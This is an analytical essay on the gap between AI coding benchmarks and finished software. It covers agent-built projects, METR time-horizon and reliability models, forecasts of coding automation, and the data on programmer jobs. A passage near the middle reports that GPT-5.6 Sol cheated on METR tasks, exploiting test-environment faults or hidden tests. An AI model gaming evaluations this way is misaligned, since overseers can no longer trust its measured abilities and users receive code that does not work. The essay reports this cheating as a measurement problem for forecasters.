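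The compiler was impressive but unfinished. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off, and it still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison. Lattner concluded that when AI automates writing code, designing it and maintaining it over the long term become more important.

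In January 2026, the company that makes the Cursor editor announced a bigger experiment, in which its agents had written more than a million lines of a new web browser, FastRender, in about a week. The line count doesn't measure how well the browser displays the pages people visit.

Lockwood noted that by late July neither the browser nor the compiler had received any commits for months. Carlini built the compiler to test the limits of the model, so its inactivity isn't a failure. But without continued work, both projects provide evidence about building software and almost no evidence about maintaining it.

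| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Existing program | Existing program | No code, but a known language |
| Time | 11 days to merge, 109 to release | About 14.5 weeks | Two weeks |
| AI cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Main check | The old program's tests | Automated tests and human review | Compiler tests and GCC |
| People's part | One engineer supervised closely | One engineer with a team | One researcher designed the tests |
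| Outcome | Released, with frequent repairs | Releases continued throughout | Experiment, not in regular use |

### When nobody has written down the right answer

In all three cases, someone had already decided what the program should do, which matters more than whether the code is new. Bun and GitHub each had a working program to copy. The compiler was new, but it was for an existing language, C, and the agents could get the right answer from GCC whenever they needed one.

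After a rewrite, the makers of the invoicing program can compare the new files with the old ones, but they have no old files when they first design the export button. However many agents they use, none can learn from the code that the accountant wants quarterly tax totals.

Gergely says that to repeat Bun's success, another team would need a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Many companies could find the money, but far fewer have a million automatic checks on their software. A company with an old, poorly tested program would first have to write them.

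OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that agents built without any earlier human code to copy. Three engineers directed Codex for five months, and the agents produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. This is good evidence that agents can keep extending one codebase for months under supervision, which neither the compiler nor the browser could show.

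The port of Bun was also about a million lines, so the new product took about 14 times as long for the same amount of code. OpenAI's team started with an older model and probably ran fewer agents at once, which accounts for some of the difference. The time people needed to decide what to build next may also account for some of it. The line and pull request counts don't show how often they had to change their minds.

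Even with a clear target, the slowest part of a rewrite may be outside the code. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says agents can finish updating an old system in months, but change management still determines how quickly the work gets done. A bank replacing its payment software, for example, has to decide what proof it will accept that the new version is right and when to move its customers over. The claim about change management is more believable because Anthropic sells the agents and would gain from promising faster results.

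### Tests that come closer to delivery

A few benchmarks are meant to test part of what these cases involve. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives agents 240 real freelance projects with the original brief and files. People compare each agent's work with what the freelancer delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

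Task length explains only part of the low score. The median project took a freelancer about 11.5 hours, and GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3.6 hours at the time. Under the simple curve used earlier, where doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, an agent with that horizon would complete about 24% of tasks of that length. The rest of the shortfall probably comes from the kind of work and how people judged it. Many of the projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional design, so the index is a better test of remote work in general than of software. The score also describes models that are now more than a year old, so it doesn't establish a current limit.

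Other benchmarks require agents to build on their own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski et al., 2026) has an agent write a program and then extend it several times as the requirements change. The agent does not know the later requirements in advance, just as the makers of the invoice export did not know that another customer would want one for receipts. None of the 11 models tested completed every stage of any of the 20 problems, and in most runs the code became more repetitive as it grew.

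Carlini saw the same weakness in the compiler, where each new feature risked breaking old ones. He reduced the damage by making the agents run stricter tests before they saved their changes. The benchmark's result is a reason for caution about leaving agents alone with a growing program. It is not a fixed limit on what agents can do with people guiding them, since OpenAI's engineers kept their product growing for five months.

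### The long road to driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known case of a technology whose demos came long before the product. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself about 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. Waymo started charging passengers in Phoenix in late 2018, usually with an employee ready to take over. In 2020 it began offering the public there rides with nobody at the wheel, 25 years after the minivan's trip and 11 years after Google started.

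Driverless cars did arrive, and they work well. Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo's cars still fail in situations that most people would understand at once. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important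 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

This history supports both sides of the argument about the last-mile gap, because the rare, difficult cases took many years to solve but the technology did work in the end. It also arrived in stages, starting with the wide, dry streets of suburban Phoenix. Software could follow a similar pattern, with agents taking over well-tested rewrites years before they can look after a hospital's records without supervision.

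The comparison with driverless cars is a much weaker guide to how many years software will take. An agent can try a task on a hundred copies of a program and keep only the best attempt, which a car cannot do at a dangerous junction. When Bun's new version cut off web requests too early, its developers released a fix 15 days later, and users could install it with one command. Most software also needs no permit, whereas a state can take driverless cars off its freeways in a day. These differences all suggest a shorter delay for ordinary business software. They matter less for software that controls aircraft or medical equipment, where a fault can kill people and regulators have to approve the product.

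Waymo had one advantage over software makers, which is that its passengers have always wanted to reach an address safely, and anyone can tell whether the car got them there. Someone who orders an invoicing program may not know what she wants until she has used it for a year, and what she wants may change in that time.

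## Turning a benchmark trend into a date

A forecaster can express the last-mile gap as a number of months. As long as time horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, even a very large gap adds only a few years to the date when agents can do a given piece of work. The delay is longer if the pace slows. A longer horizon doesn't help where the remaining work depends on people or on events such as the end of a tax year.

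### The size of the delay

Suppose the best models' horizon is H today and doubles every D months, so that after t months it is H × 2^(t/D). A benchmark suggests that agents can do a task of length L once their horizon reaches L. In real delivery they may need a horizon g times as long, because requests are vague, codebases are large and reviewers are strict. The horizon then has to grow by a further factor of g. That takes log2(g) doublings, where log2(g) is the number of times you have to double 1 to reach g, and each doubling takes D months:

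delay = D × log2(g)

Neither H nor L appears in the result, so the delay is the same for a one-hour fix and a one-month project if g is the same for both.

| Gap (g) | Doublings | Delay if D is 3.6 months | Delay if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 | 10 | 36 months | 70 months |

At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a forecaster who thinks the gap is tenfold when it is a hundredfold will be wrong by only a year. Mistakes about the doubling time matter more because the delay is proportional to it. For a hundredfold gap, METR's longest and shortest January estimates of the doubling time, 196 and 89 days, give delays of about 43 and 19 months.

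Two sources give rough estimates of g. In METR's study of what maintainers would merge, the horizon judged by tests was about six times the horizon judged by maintainers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 20 times for GPT-5. Naam's comparison of benchmark scores with OpenAI's internal tasks gave a factor of 33. At a 3.6-month doubling time, these gaps amount to 9 to 18 months. The estimates come from different tasks, and the maintainers reviewed code from models that are now old, so none of them measures today's gap.

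### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that g is the same for every task, but the gap may grow with the size of the project. Suppose g is 1 (no gap) for a one-hour task and doubles whenever the project gets twice as long. Then g is 10 for a ten-hour project and 100 for a 100-hour one, which gives delays of 12 and 24 months. The length of real projects that agents can handle would double every 7.2 months, even though the benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6.

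Cotra gives a reason to expect the opposite. Several people can almost never split up the work of debugging one failing test, but most projects that take months consist of smaller pieces that different people can build. If every project could be fully divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Even so, agents would need a two-month horizon instead of a six-month one, which they would reach almost six months sooner at the current pace.

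A stage that depends on people doesn't get faster when the horizon grows, and it limits output as the weak-link model describes. The formula then gives a date for only the agents' part of the work. If the makers of the invoice export have to wait until the end of the tax year to learn what the accountant wanted, the forecaster should add that wait to the delay, because it doesn't depend on D.

The trend can also bend. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before. Closing a hundredfold gap would then take about 32 months instead of 24. If each doubling took 10% less time, it would take about 18 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 36. (The doubling times would add up to 3.6/0.1, or 36 months, however many doublings there were.)

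Forecasters cannot determine from past data which of these curves to use. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable trend models to METR's results and finds that they match the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the single parameter that sets whether doublings get easier or harder can move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

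### Reliability, converted into months

The formula can also show how long customers would have to wait for success rates well above 50%. The simplest estimate comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50% horizon, h, is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

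p = 0.5^(t/h)

If long tasks were chains of steps and one uncorrected failure ruined the whole chain, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p as t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). At 99%, the horizon is 0.0145h, or about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would therefore complete 35-minute tasks 99% of the time. If g is 69 and horizons double every 3.6 months, the delay is 22 months. Ord estimated about four years, using the seven-month doubling time of early 2025. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, which adds another 12 months at the recent pace. This resembles Karpathy's march of nines, except that each nine takes the same amount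 of time rather than the same amount of work.

METR does publish horizons at 80% success, which we can compare with the model. Under the model, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives those for o3 and GPT-5. All the figures below are METR's first estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
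|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | Just over 1 hour | About 14 |

Every ratio is above 3.1, so these agents were less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts. The ratio also rises down the table, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, as a METR researcher's note on the limits of time horizons explains (METR (2026)). METR fits one curve with two parameters to all of an agent's results, so getting better at very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower an agent's 80% horizon. METR also found in March that it had mistakenly included an extra penalty term when fitting the curves, and METR (2026) corrected them.

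Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, and typically about 0.6. Ord had already suggested that this could happen if some tasks are harder per minute than others, because agents would fail at the hard ones early and the surviving attempts would mostly be at easier tasks.

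With a falling failure rate, agents do better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon but worse on shorter ones. In the delay formula, this divides the delay by k.

| Success rate needed | Delay, constant failure rate | Delay if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 57 months |

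These delays assume a 3.6-month doubling time. The data do not show which curve to trust at very high success rates. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. That difference alone makes the forecast date for a given 99% horizon about 16 months later under the Weibull. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, slightly prefers the Weibull but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

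Hamilton also points out that both kinds of success may be out of reach because even the best systems make some errors at random. If an agent fails 2% of tasks, however short, it has no 99% horizon. Doubling its 50% horizon would not give it one, and the delay would depend on how fast that 2% failure rate falls.

Perfect reliability may be the wrong standard, though, because people fail too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The trend reaches human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. But those people were new to the work, so matching their reliability is a weak standard for finished software.

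Human success does fall more slowly with task length. In METR's early data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than a fifth of those that took 12. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the chance of success each time task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, agents that learned to do the same could close much of the reliability gap on long projects, even if they made just as many mistakes.

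### How uncertain the starting point is

The formula gives a delay, and to get a date the forecaster also needs to know today's horizon. For the newest models, that depends partly on how METR treats cheating. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

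| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than 16 months of progress at the recent pace. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

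For a forecast of finished software, the usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures is the most sensible of the three. An agent that reads the hidden tests and writes code to satisfy them has not built a working invoice export. But the rule may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Excluding the attempts also has a drawback, since it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

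METR relied partly on the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is a reasonable way to judge a single model, but a forecaster who accepts the conclusion can't then use GPT-5.6 Sol as new evidence that the trend has continued.

Two reanalyses from late 2026 support the trend more than the individual horizons. In November, ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human timings barely changed the doubling time. But if METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of trend. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, or one to two months of trend.

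The doubling time does not change, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and newer models, whose horizons depend most on those tasks, would be improving faster than METR's chart shows.

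In October, Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned what an hour of horizon means. They used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human, instead of assuming that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. On all 12 measures they tried, their curve predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's did. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

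Nobody knows the shape of that curve beyond about 30 hours, where the old tasks ran out. If difficulty is flat between a week's work and a month's, as it might be if month-long projects divide easily into smaller tasks, horizons could rise quickly without much improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply there, the same improvement would produce a much longer doubling time. So a forecaster who extends the line to month-long projects is guessing about the tasks as well as the models. Kinniment and colleagues measured longer tasks in November, but the title of their update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

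### A date worked out

Suppose we want to forecast when agents will deliver 40-hour features that maintainers would accept 80% of the time. In November 2026 the best models' 50% horizon was about 40 hours. Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that meeting maintainers' standards requires a horizon about six times as long, and the o3 and GPT-5 results suggest a factor of about five for 80% reliability.

If the two requirements are separate, g is 5 × 6, or 30. The delay is then 18 months at the recent pace, which puts the date in spring 2028, or 34 months at a seven-month doubling time, which puts it in autumn 2029. But a more reliable agent probably also writes code that maintainers like better. If the requirements overlap completely, g is only 6, and the dates move up to late summer 2027 and spring 2028.

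This range of about two years doesn't account for uncertainty in the starting horizon or the chance that the trend speeds up or slows down. It also covers only clear requests for features in existing projects, not the work of finding out what the customer wants.

### How published forecasts treat the gap

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. For one of the methods behind its dates, "benchmarks and gaps", the forecasters first estimated when models would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. They then listed what separates those tasks from real work, such as larger codebases and the lack of quick feedback, and estimated how long each difference would take to overcome. This method requires forecasters to name every part of the gap between the benchmark and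 real work, but the total will be too long if one advance closes several parts at once.

The group's later AI Futures Model forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The first version assumed that this requires a certain 80% time horizon, and that one number represents most of the gap. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

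Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using. His median date moved by more than that, from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because he had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months. At a steady four months per doubling, the 11 doublings from Opus 4.6's one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours would still take until late 2029. The mid-2028 date depends on doubling times getting shorter or on AI speeding up its own development.

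By August the group had become less confident in the horizon method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Uplift has the advantage of accounting for any time the engineers lose to checking and repairs.

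Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the delay formula applies again. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

That date is very sensitive to present uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from METR's second trial, would push it back to 2030. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed, so the self-reported figure from Anthropic's survey deserves considerable suspicion.

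The three forecasters also combined their methods differently. Kokotajlo's median arrival date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that one would arrive after October 2070. All three were forecasting what would happen if companies went as fast as they technically could.

Less than three months later they revised their views sharply, mostly because of METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI itself sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means a system that a company would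 choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

In one method, the forecasters ran the old model with many different settings and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. The median date in those runs was February 2027. But the runs came from a small part of the model's range of settings, and the model had just failed to predict the present, for reasons the forecasters had not firmly established. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

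The revision is also no more reliable than the estimate behind it. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public version had several plausible interpretations.

Other forecasters give much later dates. METR's simpler model, published in February, uses eight parameters instead of 33 and forecasts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

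Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The two groups' milestones are similar, so a different estimate of the last-mile gap can't explain the disagreement on its own. A delay of 19 years is more than 60 doublings at the recent pace, so the gap would have to be a factor of more than a billion billion. Anyone who expects 2047 must think the trend will slow a great deal, or that something other than task length will hold AI back. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic.

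### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of benchmark progress have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

One of their largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified. They predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. In a separate survey, forecasters expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. An agent that solved none of the problems OpenAI's audit found faulty could score at most about 84%. Both predictions were above that, so the forecasters were too optimistic about the benchmark as well as the models.

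They slightly underestimated revenue, predicting an annualised $18 billion for the leading company, while OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Revenue is poor evidence of how much work AI finishes, but it shows that the slower benchmark progress had not kept customers away.

Some expectations for 2025 were higher still. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, fell well short, and Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass eight hours, six months later.

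In January 2026, Cotra erred the other way, with a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent acceleration was real. According to Faisal, the best models had reached about 40 hours by November. The January median was therefore less than one doubling too low, an error of under three months by the delay formula, and the result was near the top of the range Cotra had considered likely.

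Cotra's revised forecast was less accurate than the original. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. With about a month left, that looks too high by 1.3 doublings, or almost five months of progress. The tasks have changed since then, so neither forecast can be compared exactly with the results, but one surprising model was not enough reason to quadruple the forecast.

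In the best-known prediction about programming, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. Some leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that point by January 2026. But AI's share of code was well below 90% at Google (75%) and among the programmers Sonar surveyed (42%), so the prediction was clearly too early for the industry as a whole.

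Amodei also expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and how to design it, so he was not predicting the end of their work. A forecaster who treated his 90% as a share of labour would have made a second, larger mistake, since Chen and Stratton found no detectable effect of agents on employment.

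## What the gap implies for programmers' jobs

Programmers will not necessarily lose their jobs as soon as AI can do their work. Employers first have to buy the tools, learn to trust them and reorganise their teams, and customers may respond to cheaper software by ordering more of it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that only a quarter of US workplaces used AI in late 2026, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. Job losses can also come before AI can do the work, if employers stop hiring because of what they expect it to do. The last-mile gap affects both the size and the timing of the change in jobs, because it determines how much human work each finished product still needs.

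### Cheaper software and the demand for it

Suppose an hour of human work delivers k times as much software as before, and the price of software falls in proportion, to 1/k of its old level. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, customers buy k^e times as much software. Each unit takes 1/k as much labour, so the labour needed, compared with before, is

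k^e / k = k^(e − 1)

If e is 1, the extra purchases exactly offset the saving in labour. Employers need fewer programmers if e is below 1 and more if it is above 1.

| Elasticity (e) | Change in labour if k is 1.3 | Change in labour if k is 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −12% | −40% |
| 1 | None | None |
| 1.5 | +14% | +67% |

The two values of k are the gains in releases and commits that Demirer and colleagues estimated for users of AI coding tools. A forecaster who treats commits as finished work will predict a large loss or gain in jobs, depending on the elasticity, and a much smaller change in either direction if they use releases instead.

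Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, describe both possibilities in *AI and Coder Employment* and say it is not clear in advance which one applies. They think a large rise in demand is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products.

The calculation assumes that customers get the whole saving. If software companies keep their prices the same, customers have no reason to buy more, and labour falls by 23% when k is 1.3 and by 64% when it is 2.8. The calculation also assumes that demand does not change for other reasons. Growth of 3% a year from other causes would raise demand by 34% over ten years. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment would then be 18% higher than today if k is 1.3, and 20% lower if k is 2.8. So the number of programmers can grow even while AI reduces the need for them.

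A constant elasticity is doubtful too. The number of new apps in the app stores rose but total use did not, which suggests that people may not want many more apps however cheap they become. Most programmers don't make consumer apps, though. Crane and Soto found that about 40% of US coders work in computer systems design and related services, much of which is contract work for other organisations. Those customers may have many projects that used to cost too much, such as an invoice export for a single accountant.

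The formula stops working once AI can do every stage. Suppose agents cut the human work on a feature from 40 hours to one. If e is 1.5, customers order so many more features that employers need 6.3 times as much labour. If agents then take over the last hour, the labour needed drops to zero, however many features customers order. Elastic demand protects jobs only while each product still needs some human time, so growing employment is weak evidence that programmers' jobs are safe in the long run.

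### What the official projections assume

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* that the number of software developers will grow 10%, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. It expects total employment to grow only 3.5%. According to Wagedex, a site that republishes the bureau's data, the bureau projects a 7.3% fall in the number of computer programmers, a much smaller occupation that it counts separately.

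This seems to support the view that work is shifting from writing code to deciding what to build. In the bureau's descriptions, developers work out what users need and design the software, while programmers turn the designs into code. But Crane and Soto concluded from developers' descriptions of their own duties that most of them are hands-on coders. If so, the job title doesn't protect developers from coding agents.

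The bureau has also lowered its projection for growth in developer jobs, from 17.9% for 2023 to 2033, to 16% for 2024 to 2034, and then to 10%. Its projection for all occupations fell only from 4% to 3.5% over the same editions, so a weaker economy explains little of the cut.

These Bureau of Labor Statistics figures are not evidence against rapid automation, because the bureau assumes it won't happen. The *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026) explains that the bureau assumes technology will advance at its historical pace. The bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. It also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections could not show mass unemployment, whatever the effects of AI.

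### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect so far concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software development is in the most exposed group.

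Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

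The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large declines in employment for software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for everyone older.

This gap came from hiring, not from employers dismissing young people. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

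Critics have suggested several causes other than AI, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested them by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |

Interest rates rose shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for them makes almost no difference. Remote work explains little of the gap here, although another team that used online profiles and job advertisements found it explained much more. Education has the largest effect. Jobs exposed to AI employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that a degree teaches, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own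 effect. The researchers therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

Occupations exposed to AI also boomed during the pandemic, so some of their later decline was a return to normal. But they had fallen back to about their pre-pandemic relative level by November 2022, and they kept falling for more than three years after that.

The national data give a better reason to doubt the size of the effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was not statistically significant. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Most programmers work in other sectors, so it matters less for conclusions about them.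 The paper also cautions that its results are descriptive and can't show how much of the gap AI caused.

With the fullest set of controls, the decline in junior hiring became statistically significant in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the earlier falls probably had other causes. The best models that year could do tasks that take a person minutes. If AI caused the decline, it did so long before it could deliver software on its own, so job losses may not depend on AI producing finished products.

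### Hiring at software employers

Firms that adopt AI often differ from other firms, so comparing their hiring can be misleading. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that firms that bought GitHub's Copilot had slightly more software engineers afterwards, but their engineering teams had already been growing.

To get around this, the study used the dates on which 5,425 large firms were due to review their existing GitHub contracts. The firms had set those dates before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023, and each review gave GitHub's salespeople a chance to offer it. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot earlier for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans.

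Among firms that adopted because of a review, hiring for technical jobs fell by about 36%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%, while hiring of juniors who run systems and infrastructure did not change. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in how many technical workers left these firms.

The 36% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3% to 65%, because a review raised the share of firms using Copilot a year later by only 19 percentage points. The method also assumes that the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, which would be false if, for example, a review led a firm to cut its whole technology budget.

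A large fall in hiring is consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding of no detectable effect on employment. Suppose a firm with 200 engineers normally loses 30 and hires 30 each year. If it cuts hiring by 36%, it hires 19 and ends the year with 189 engineers. That 5.5% fall is too small for Chen and Stratton's estimate for engineers to rule out.

Crane and Soto used a monthly household survey to study coders across the US economy. They compared actual employment with what it would have been if coders had kept the same share of jobs within each industry, which removes the effect of a general slump in technology companies. Coder employment was still growing, but about 3% a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. After three years, that would leave it about 9% below the old trend.

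If AI caused the whole shortfall, the outlook for jobs depends on how much the last-mile gap has limited productivity so far. A 9% fall in labour fits a 1.3-fold productivity gain with an elasticity of about 0.65, or a 2.8-fold gain with an elasticity of about 0.91. If better models raise productivity to ten times its original level, labour falls by 55% with the lower elasticity and by 19% with the higher one. A forecaster who thinks the gap has held productivity back should therefore expect larger job losses if it closes, because a small productivity gain has already eliminated a noticeable number of jobs.

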